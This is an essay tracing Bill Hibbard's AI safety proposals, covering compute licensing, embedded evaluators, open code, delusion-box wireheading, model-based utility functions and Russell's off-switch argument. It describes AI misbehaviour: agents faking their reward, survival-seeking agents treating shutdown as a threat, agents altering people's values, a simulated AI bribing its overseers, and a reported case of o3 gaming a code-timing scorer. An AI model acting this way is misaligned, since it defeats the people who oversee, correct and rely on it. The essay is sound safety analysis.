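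As algorithms improve, developers need less computing power to build an equally capable machine, so any fixed limit on computing power gradually stops covering the machines it was meant for. Hibbard's Novamente wild card was an extreme case of this problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. This measures the model instead of the hardware, but Kaplan pointed out that it leaves out what the model learns afterwards through reinforcement learning.

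### Inspectors by invitation

Hibbard's idea of inspectors inside design teams has partly come true without the draft law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. METR publishes its own findings, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups the following month.

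These evaluators can see a great deal, but they can't refuse a license. In Hibbard's scheme, designers had to prove their case to the inspectors, and a project that failed to do so was illegal. A company that disagrees with METR can carry on and accept the bad publicity. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledged that there were still no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund their work. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, partly because Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it has given METR. That criticism is fair, but published outside reports can still help create the informed public on which Hibbard's whole plan depended.

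Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants legislation as well, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for it. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include embedded evaluators and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", and Hibbard had a similar view of Joy's ban. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) instead wants to pause as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.

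### Collective Volition

Under Yudkowsky's next plan, Collective Volition, a powerful program without a mind of its own would predict what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more and thought faster. If the predictions converged, they would guide a superintelligence. Otherwise, the program would not create one.

In December 2005 Hibbard objected that the plan still ignored politics. He took its position to be that people shouldn't fight over the design of AI, because well-meaning and ill-meaning builders were equally likely to fail. He inferred that the institute would have to build AI first, and he couldn't imagine it beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the US Department of Defense. Even if it did, he expected the government to take over the project. He cited the case of George Davida, a computer scientist in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977 and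 received a government secrecy order. The precedent is weaker than Hibbard made it sound, because officials withdrew the order within months after public protest.

His best objection was that predictions cover a range of possible futures, and there might be no single wish that holds across all of them. The program would then stop, but nothing in the plan would prevent another group from building a superintelligence by other means.

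Hibbard also argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem cast doubt on the institute's hope of proving that a machine's goals would never change. The theorem shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, but it doesn't follow that a statement about a machine's goals is one of them. He also relied on the physicist Roger Penrose's argument, which most logicians reject, that such systems must be less capable than human minds.

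Hibbard kept returning to the question of enforcement. In *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, sent through a Stanford address in May 2006, he asked whether the institute intended its AI to take over the world before governments could react. If not, he asked, how would anyone enforce its design "other than through government action" (Hibbard, 2006)?

### From inspectors to open code

*Open Source AI* (2008) argued that the public, as well as inspectors, should see the designs of superhuman machines. Hibbard compared the builders of these machines to legislators and company directors, who make decisions for other people and may be tempted to serve themselves. He argued that because the builders act for all of humanity, whether they like it or not, humanity should be able to see what they are doing. Publishing the designs would also let more people look for errors. This mattered to him because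 he doubted that anyone could prove a machine would stay friendly, and thought that even a published proof would need many readers to check it.

Hibbard agreed that government secrecy about the details of nuclear weapons had arguably helped. He thought AI was different because using nuclear weapons destroys wealth and the legitimacy of whoever uses them, while an elite that used AI selfishly would become richer and more powerful. He also cited his experience with Vis5D, a program for drawing storms, whose open code never caused the trouble he had feared. He admitted that this evidence was anecdotal, and such a program was unlikely to attract many dangerous users.

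By 2015 Hibbard was most worried about AI that people couldn't see. In *AI Development Should Be More Transparent* (2015), he described systems built into the networks of Google, Facebook and Amazon that could find patterns among millions of people and use those patterns to sell products or win votes. He acknowledged that competing companies have valid reasons for secrecy, and that his own article was on a free Google site. In March 2016 he launched a petition with Goertzel, the robot maker David Hanson and two others. *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, by Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues, asked for openness about what AI is used for and how it works, and argued that outside programmers would find its flaws as they do in the Linux operating system.

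The blogger Scott Alexander had already argued against open code in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a response to the founding of OpenAI. He imagined a careful Dr. Good, who works out how to build a superintelligence but waits to test it, and a Dr. Amoral, who downloads her published plans and switches the machine on. He argued that openness lets the most careless person in the world decide when the machine is first run. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, raised a similar worry in the petition's discussion group, in the thread *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016). She supported transparency but thought it dangerous to publish the code of advanced AI, which might be full of bugs or fall into the wrong hands.

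Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, replied the next day that Dr. Amoral would need more than the code. He argued that the first human-level machines would need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and would have to interact with the world to gain knowledge. Both would slow the takeoff and make a project hard to hide, so governments with strong public support could find and stop it. He also asked how anyone could know that Dr. Good was good, citing Volkswagen, whose emissions software did something different from what the company said while trade secrecy protected the lie.

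This reply depends heavily on computers staying scarce. In 2003 Hibbard expected illegal projects to be exposed by their need for expert designers and large computers. Publishing the designs reduces the need for expert designers. McCandlish's disclosure somewhat weakens the second constraint, although even 10^25 operations in 100 days would take more than a thousand H100s. The Volkswagen comparison fits older software better than current AI. Engineers can read a car's code to see what it does, but a language model's behavior comes mostly from billions of numbers set during training, so they can learn little about it from the published code.

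In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom was more cautious than either side. He judged the short-term effects of openness to be mostly beneficial and the longer-term effects to be complex.

Hibbard still supported inspection. In an email to the group that month, he suggested that governments might monitor AI projects, as they do weapons and banks, according to how much computing power the projects had. He called his instincts "somewhat libertarian", but thought a fully libertarian approach to AI would be a disaster for humanity.

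Hibbard had made a similar admission in the preface to his 2014 book, where he called the design it proposes "collectivist and intrusive". The machine would need enough information about everyone to predict what they would value. He preferred this to giving each person or group a private AI, because those AIs would compete and safety rules would be hard to enforce on all of them. He suggested letting people refuse to be observed or modeled, but those who refused would have no direct influence on the machine's actions, and only other people's compassion would protect them.

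## The designs of 2012 to 2014: utility computed from a learned model of the world

From 2012 Hibbard designed machines that have no reward signal to tamper with. They compute their score from their model of the world. A thermostat built this way would not score higher because of a lamp beside its sensor if its model showed that the rooms were still cold. The designs address a problem that two other researchers had formalized in 2011.

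### The delusion box

Wireheading takes its name from a 1954 experiment in which rats neglected food to press a bar that sent current into the reward centers of their brains. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau gave artificial agents a similar option, a "delusion box" that sits between the world and the agent's inputs. At each step, the agent sends the box a small program along with its ordinary action, and the program can rewrite whatever the agent observes next.

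Ring and Orseau considered four kinds of agent. An agent that maximizes reward programs the box to show the highest reward forever. An agent with a goal makes the box display the observations that count as reaching the goal, and one that scores points for predicting its inputs makes them easy to predict. Only the agent that seeks new knowledge mostly leaves the box alone, because it can learn more from the world than from a program it wrote itself.

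The reward seeker can start using the box before it is certain that the box exists. If it can earn an average reward of *r* by honest means, it will start, at the latest, when it puts the probability that the box exists above 1/(2 − *r*), or about 83 percent when *r* is 0.8. It can become more certain by exploring. Ring and Orseau call their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and not all of the arguments are proofs. This result is hard to dispute, though, because the agent's score is one of its inputs.

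A machine that fakes its own reward can still be dangerous, because it can see everything else accurately and keeps its ability to reason. Ring and Orseau also considered a special case in which the world can alter the agent's code. They argued that a reward seeker's best strategy is then identical to that of an agent built only to survive, to which anyone who might switch it off would be a threat.

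### Scoring the world instead of the signal

Hibbard found his answer by thinking about his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen, reasonably happy. He cared about the dogs as they appeared in his mental picture of the house, and fooling his own eyes and ears would not have helped them.

His journal paper *Model-based Utility Functions* gives an agent the same habit in two steps. The agent first chooses the most probable explanation of everything that has happened to it:

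λ(h) = the program q in Q that maximizes P(h | q) × ρ(q)

Here *h* is the history of the agent's actions and observations, and *Q* is the set of programs that might describe the world. P(h | q) is the probability that program *q* would produce those observations in response to those actions. ρ(q) is the probability the agent gave *q* before observing anything. Hibbard sets ρ(q) at 2 to the power −|q|, where |q| is the program's length, so a program one bit longer than another is chosen over it only if it makes the history more than twice as probable. The chosen program, λ(h), becomes the environment model, q₀.

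These programs include an element of chance, so even the best one leaves some doubt about what is going on out of sight. In the second step, the agent averages over the possibilities:

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) × u₀(h, z), summed over every z in Z

Each *z* is one possible history of the model's internal states, such as the temperature of every room through the night, and *Z* is the set of all of them. P(z | h, q₀) is the probability of *z* according to the model, given *h*, what the agent has done and seen. The designers' rule, u₀, scores each combination of *h* and *z* between 0 and 1. The average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities, is u(h), the utility the agent tries to maximize.

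The thermostat can serve as an illustration, with invented numbers.

| Action | True value | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work: heat the rooms | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Self-delude: light the lamp beside the sensor | 0.1 | 1.0 |

A reward seeker lights the lamp because it expects a reward of 1.0 for that and only 0.8 for heating the rooms. If a model-based agent has an accurate model, it assigns lighting the lamp a utility of 0.1, so it heats the rooms, which it still values at 0.8.

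Hibbard worked through two toy worlds made of true-or-false variables. In the first, three linked variables run through a repeating cycle, with a 1 percent chance of a disturbance at each step. The agent sees two of them and scores a point whenever it guesses the third correctly. It also has a delusion box, which lets it overwrite both of its observations. If it overwrites them permanently, it loses track of the cycle and guesses right only half the time. Hibbard's 2014 book gives its accuracy with real observations as 99 percent. Under his rules it should be 100 percent, because the hidden variable copies one that the agent saw a step earlier, but with either figure the agent does better with real observations.

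In the second world, the agent has to predict a variable it can see. The variable keeps its value for four steps, then takes a new one at random. An agent that watches the variable is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, averaging 0.875, while an agent that blinds itself averages 0.5.

In both cases the agent keeps observing the world because it needs information to score well. But in a world without chance, an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything and loses nothing by blinding itself. Hibbard replied in the book that our universe is fundamentally random, so no agent will ever be able to predict everything.

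Hibbard proved that an agent able to rewrite its own program won't give itself an easier utility function, provided that it discounts the future at a constant rate, nothing outside can read or change its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. The agent judges any replacement program by its current utility function. To look better, a replacement would have to choose a better action at some later point than the present program would. But the present program, by definition, always chooses the best action available, so no such replacement exists.

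Hibbard pointed out that the proof isn't specific to model-based agents. A reward seeker would keep its utility function too, so the result holds for bad goals as well as good ones. The proof also assumes an agent that can compute its best action exactly, which no real machine can do.

### Finding the right thing in the model

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they can only describe what the agent should look for in it. Hibbard's example is "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The agent must then find John Smith and something that corresponds to health in its model. It may find no match, or several. Hibbard expected designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that work, and he assumed that algorithms would be available to match those descriptions to the model.

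Much depends on that assumption. Yudkowsky had asked, when discussing smileys, which things a machine would count as a smile, and a similar question arises here about which part of the model counts as John Smith. A model-based agent has no reason to fake his medical records, but it will look after the wrong thing if the description picks out the wrong part of the model.

The model also has to be accurate. In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) answered that an agent with a bad model will have simpler troubles than wireheading. If he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head trying to dry his hair. This is true of gross errors, which people would notice early, but a narrower error is more worrying. The thermostat might be very competent at everything except telling a warm sensor from a warm room. In the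 invented example above, it would then light the lamp if it thought the altered reading was more than 78 percent likely to be true.

Hibbard's agent used the mathematical framework of Hutter's earlier theory of ideal agents. In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) accepted that the agent doesn't wirehead, but objected that somebody still has to specify its utility function. This is hard for a vague aim such as making humans happy, and harder still if the model is a neural network that its designers can't interpret.

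Their alternative keeps the reward but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. For each action, the agent predicts both the reward its sensor will show and the reward the true utility function would probably give. It may take an action only if the two predictions agree in every state the action could bring about. Lighting the lamp fails this test because the agent is sure that the reading will be perfect but not that the true score will be. Everitt and Hutter left open how to choose the agent's starting beliefs so that the predictions agree whenever nobody has tampered with anything.

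### Asking people today about tomorrow

Hibbard proposed that the machine learn its utility function from people. In April 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, head of the Singularity Institute, invited him to a public exchange, *Muehlhauser Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). Hibbard called a passage in one of the institute's papers "overly pessimistic about machines learning human values", reasoning that people are good at learning what others value.

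He did agree that people can't write their values down. The book cites an experiment in which men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes handed them the one they had rejected. Many happily explained why they had preferred it. Hibbard compared the problem to translation software, which had improved when programmers stopped relying on linguists' rules and let programs learn from large amounts of real language.

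A machine powerful enough to learn human values is dangerous until it has learned them. In *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), Hibbard split the work between two agents. The first builds a model of the world, including every person in it, and reports the model without acting. It needs some actions to learn from, so many separate AI systems of human-level ability talk to people in its place. Hibbard proved that the first agent has nothing to gain from a false report, because it has to explain a history that has already ended and doesn't predict how people will use the model.

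But the plan requires safe human-level AI before it can start. The book argues that none of these AI helpers could learn enough about society to control it, because each talks to only one person and never to the other helpers. This isolation limits the damage a helper could do, but the helper could still manipulate or harm the person it talks to.

The second agent acts in the world. It scores a possible future by using its model of each person to predict how that person would rate it, from 0 to 1. Hibbard noticed that modeling people as they would be in that future brings back the flaw he had admitted in his 2001 proposal, since the agent could alter people to be easily pleased. He therefore had the agent use models of people as they are now, with each modeled person exploring the future through an interactive display. Another illustration with invented numbers shows the difference.

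| Action | Rating by people as they would be afterward | Rating by people as they are now |
|---|---|---|
| Build better hospitals | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Operate on everyone's brain so that anything pleases them | 1.0 | 0.05 |

Future ratings favor the surgery, and present ratings favor the hospitals. The full rule is:

u₀(h′, z′) = Σ f(u_d(h₀)(h_d(z′))) / |D₀|, summed over every person d in D₀

D₀ is the list of people alive when the second agent starts, and |D₀| is their number. Because the list is fixed, the agent has no reason to create new people who are easy to please. The history up to that moment is h₀, h′ is a longer history that extends it, and z′ is one way the world might go. h_d(z′) is what happens to person *d* in that future, and u_d(h₀) gives that person's values at h₀. The function *f* rises more slowly as ratings get higher, so the agent gains most by helping the people who are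 worst off. With f(x) = (3x − x²)/2, for example, raising a rating from 0.1 to 0.2 adds about twice as much as raising one from 0.8 to 0.9.

Hibbard argued that this agent won't cause human extinction as a side effect of another plan, because every sane person rates extinction close to zero. This is a good reason to expect the agent not to choose extinction knowingly, but it doesn't cover a disaster that the model fails to predict. Hibbard admitted that he couldn't prove the agent would avoid all unintended behavior.

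Present values can also be poor guides. In the book, Hibbard asked whether we would want our world run by the prejudices of past centuries, and he concluded that the agent must regularly update its record of what people value. But an agent that maximizes people's current values has a reason to prevent an update, because the update would lead it to do things that score badly by those values. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, called this conflict "motivated value selection", and Hibbard redesigned the agent because of it.

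### Simulations and upgrades

Hibbard's second paper at the 2012 conference, *Decision Support for Safe AI Design*, draws on his years in weather graphics. It proposes running an AI design inside a simulated world and letting the designers explore the result, in a system that would combine Vis5D with Google Earth. The simulation shows the future that the AI expects to create, even if the real future would differ, so designers can see whether they would want to live there.

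The simulated AI might try to bribe its audience by displaying an offer to work for them in the real world if they changed the simulation in its favor. Hibbard defined its utility only within the simulation, set that utility to zero after a fixed end date, and let nobody look until the run was over. By then a bribe would be useless to the AI. He thought the people using the system were the greatest risk, because they might be tempted to release the AI for their own benefit. The method also can't reveal any harm that the learned model leaves out.

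Hibbard redesigned his formulas in 2014 because the earlier ones couldn't judge the value of an upgrade. A machine can't work out what it would compute on a faster computer without having that computer. Benja Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher, explained Hibbard's solution simply in an email that Hibbard (2015) answered that February. If a machine's score has gone up after every past upgrade, the machine can predict that another upgrade will help, without simulating its improved self.

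Hibbard called this a self-modeling agent. It works out how valuable each of its past actions turned out to be and learns to predict the value of the next. What it learns includes the regular updating of human values, so the updates are part of what it maximizes and it has less reason to remove them. It can also act at random when a rival has learned to predict it.

However, an agent that learns from people's changing values can learn that changing them increases its utility. Hibbard (2015) took up this problem in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, a paper for a workshop in Austin that January, and the book sets out a test for it. The agent compares how people before an action and people after it would rate the same events. If the first group would give them 0.5 and the second 0.9, the extra 0.4 comes from a change in the people, and the action scores zero. The strictest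 version of the test rejects an action if the ratings rise at any later time, while two looser versions use the average or the trend.

The test is clever, but it doesn't separate the machine's influence from anything else that happened to people in the meantime. Hibbard also expected a good AI to improve people's values by educating them. If that education made people more content with the same events, the test would score it zero, while a machine that made everyone harder to please would pass.

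### The book and its reception

Hibbard combined these pieces in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*. It opens with an imaginary company, Omniscience, whose talking assistants know every customer and how customers influence one another. No human could understand what the system has learned, so the company's chief executive gives up and tells it to maximize profits. In chapters 2 to 4, Hibbard argues for instructing machines through utility functions and explains how machines can learn models of a finite universe. Chapter 5 describes harmful actions, such as seizing computers, that a machine might take as steps toward an innocent goal.

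Chapter 6 of the book covers model-based utility functions, and chapter 7 covers scoring by present values. Chapter 8 switches to the self-modeling agent and adds a stage between watching and acting, when engineers force upgrades and damage on the machine so that it learns their effects before it makes its own choices. Chapter 9 covers testing in simulation, and the book ends with politics and the search for meaning. Hibbard gave up on proving that such a machine would keep following its design, and suggested estimating the chance of failure and reducing it.

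Muehlhauser interviewed Hibbard about the book for MIRI's *Bill Hibbard on Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015). He raised an objection from the computer scientist Michael Littman, who had compared this kind of work to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Hibbard replied that early car designers could have foreseen the main dangers, since they knew that people would travel at speed next to stored fuel. He argued that we similarly know that a useful AI will have detailed knowledge of people and that nobody will be able to check everything it does.

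He added that his mathematics covers any agent with complete and consistent preferences, because a utility function can represent them. But a framework broad enough to describe nearly any agent reveals little about the one that engineers will build, and real systems may not have consistent preferences. Hibbard also admitted that the link between the technical chapters and the one on politics "is weak".

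Hibbard's most receptive audience was the institute he had criticized for a decade. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on its site, predicts that advanced AI will value states of the world instead of reward, and cites his 2012 work for this kind of goal system. He won the safety prize and became a research associate in December 2012, and was still writing to the associates' mailing list in 2015. But he says the prize-winning paper "has since been largely forgotten".

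### The comparison with Stuart Russell

In 2019 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, published *Human Compatible*. He proposed that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, that it should begin uncertain about what they are, and that it should learn about them from human behavior. Hibbard (2019) called the book's agreement with his 2012 paper "a form of vindication" in *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*.

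Hibbard and Russell both want the machine to learn a separate model of each person's preferences. Both also suggest showing people possible futures and asking what they think, though Russell would use films and Hibbard prefers interactive displays. Hibbard proposed this seven years before Russell. He conceded that his paper should have cited research on inverse reinforcement learning, which infers goals from behavior. Russell had helped found that field by 2000.

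They differ over uncertainty, which is central to Russell's plan for keeping control. Suppose a machine assigns a 60 percent chance that its plan is worth +1 to its owner and a 40 percent chance that it is worth −1. Going ahead has an expected value of 0.2. If the machine first gives the owner a chance to switch it off, and the owner would do so only if the plan were harmful, the expected value is 0.6. A machine that remains unsure therefore has a reason to accept correction.

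Hibbard's 2012 agent has no such reason. Hibbard matches Russell's second principle to the first stage of his own design, in which the machine knows nothing about people's values but doesn't act either. He also says that his agent keeps every possible preference open "using Bayesian logic", but his formula selects the single most probable model and drops the rest. The second agent averages any remaining doubt into one score and plans with that score fixed, so an answer from its owner has no value to it until the next update. Russell's book supports Hibbard's general aim but relies on a safeguard that the 2012 paper lacks.

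### Tampering with the score today

A real model has since shown the behavior that Ring and Orseau described with an imaginary box. In June 2025 METR reported that it had asked o3, an OpenAI model, to write a faster version of a piece of code. The model searched the scoring program for the correct answer, which the scorer had already computed, and returned that. It also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time the code properly. METR then asked it ten times whether this was what the user had intended, and it answered no each time.

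So o3 could tell fast code from a fast clock reading, as Hibbard's design requires, but it pursued the fast reading anyway. A model-based utility function would score the code's real speed. To build one, engineers would have to find which of a language model's billions of numbers represent real speed and tie the model's goals to them, and they still have no reliable way to do that.
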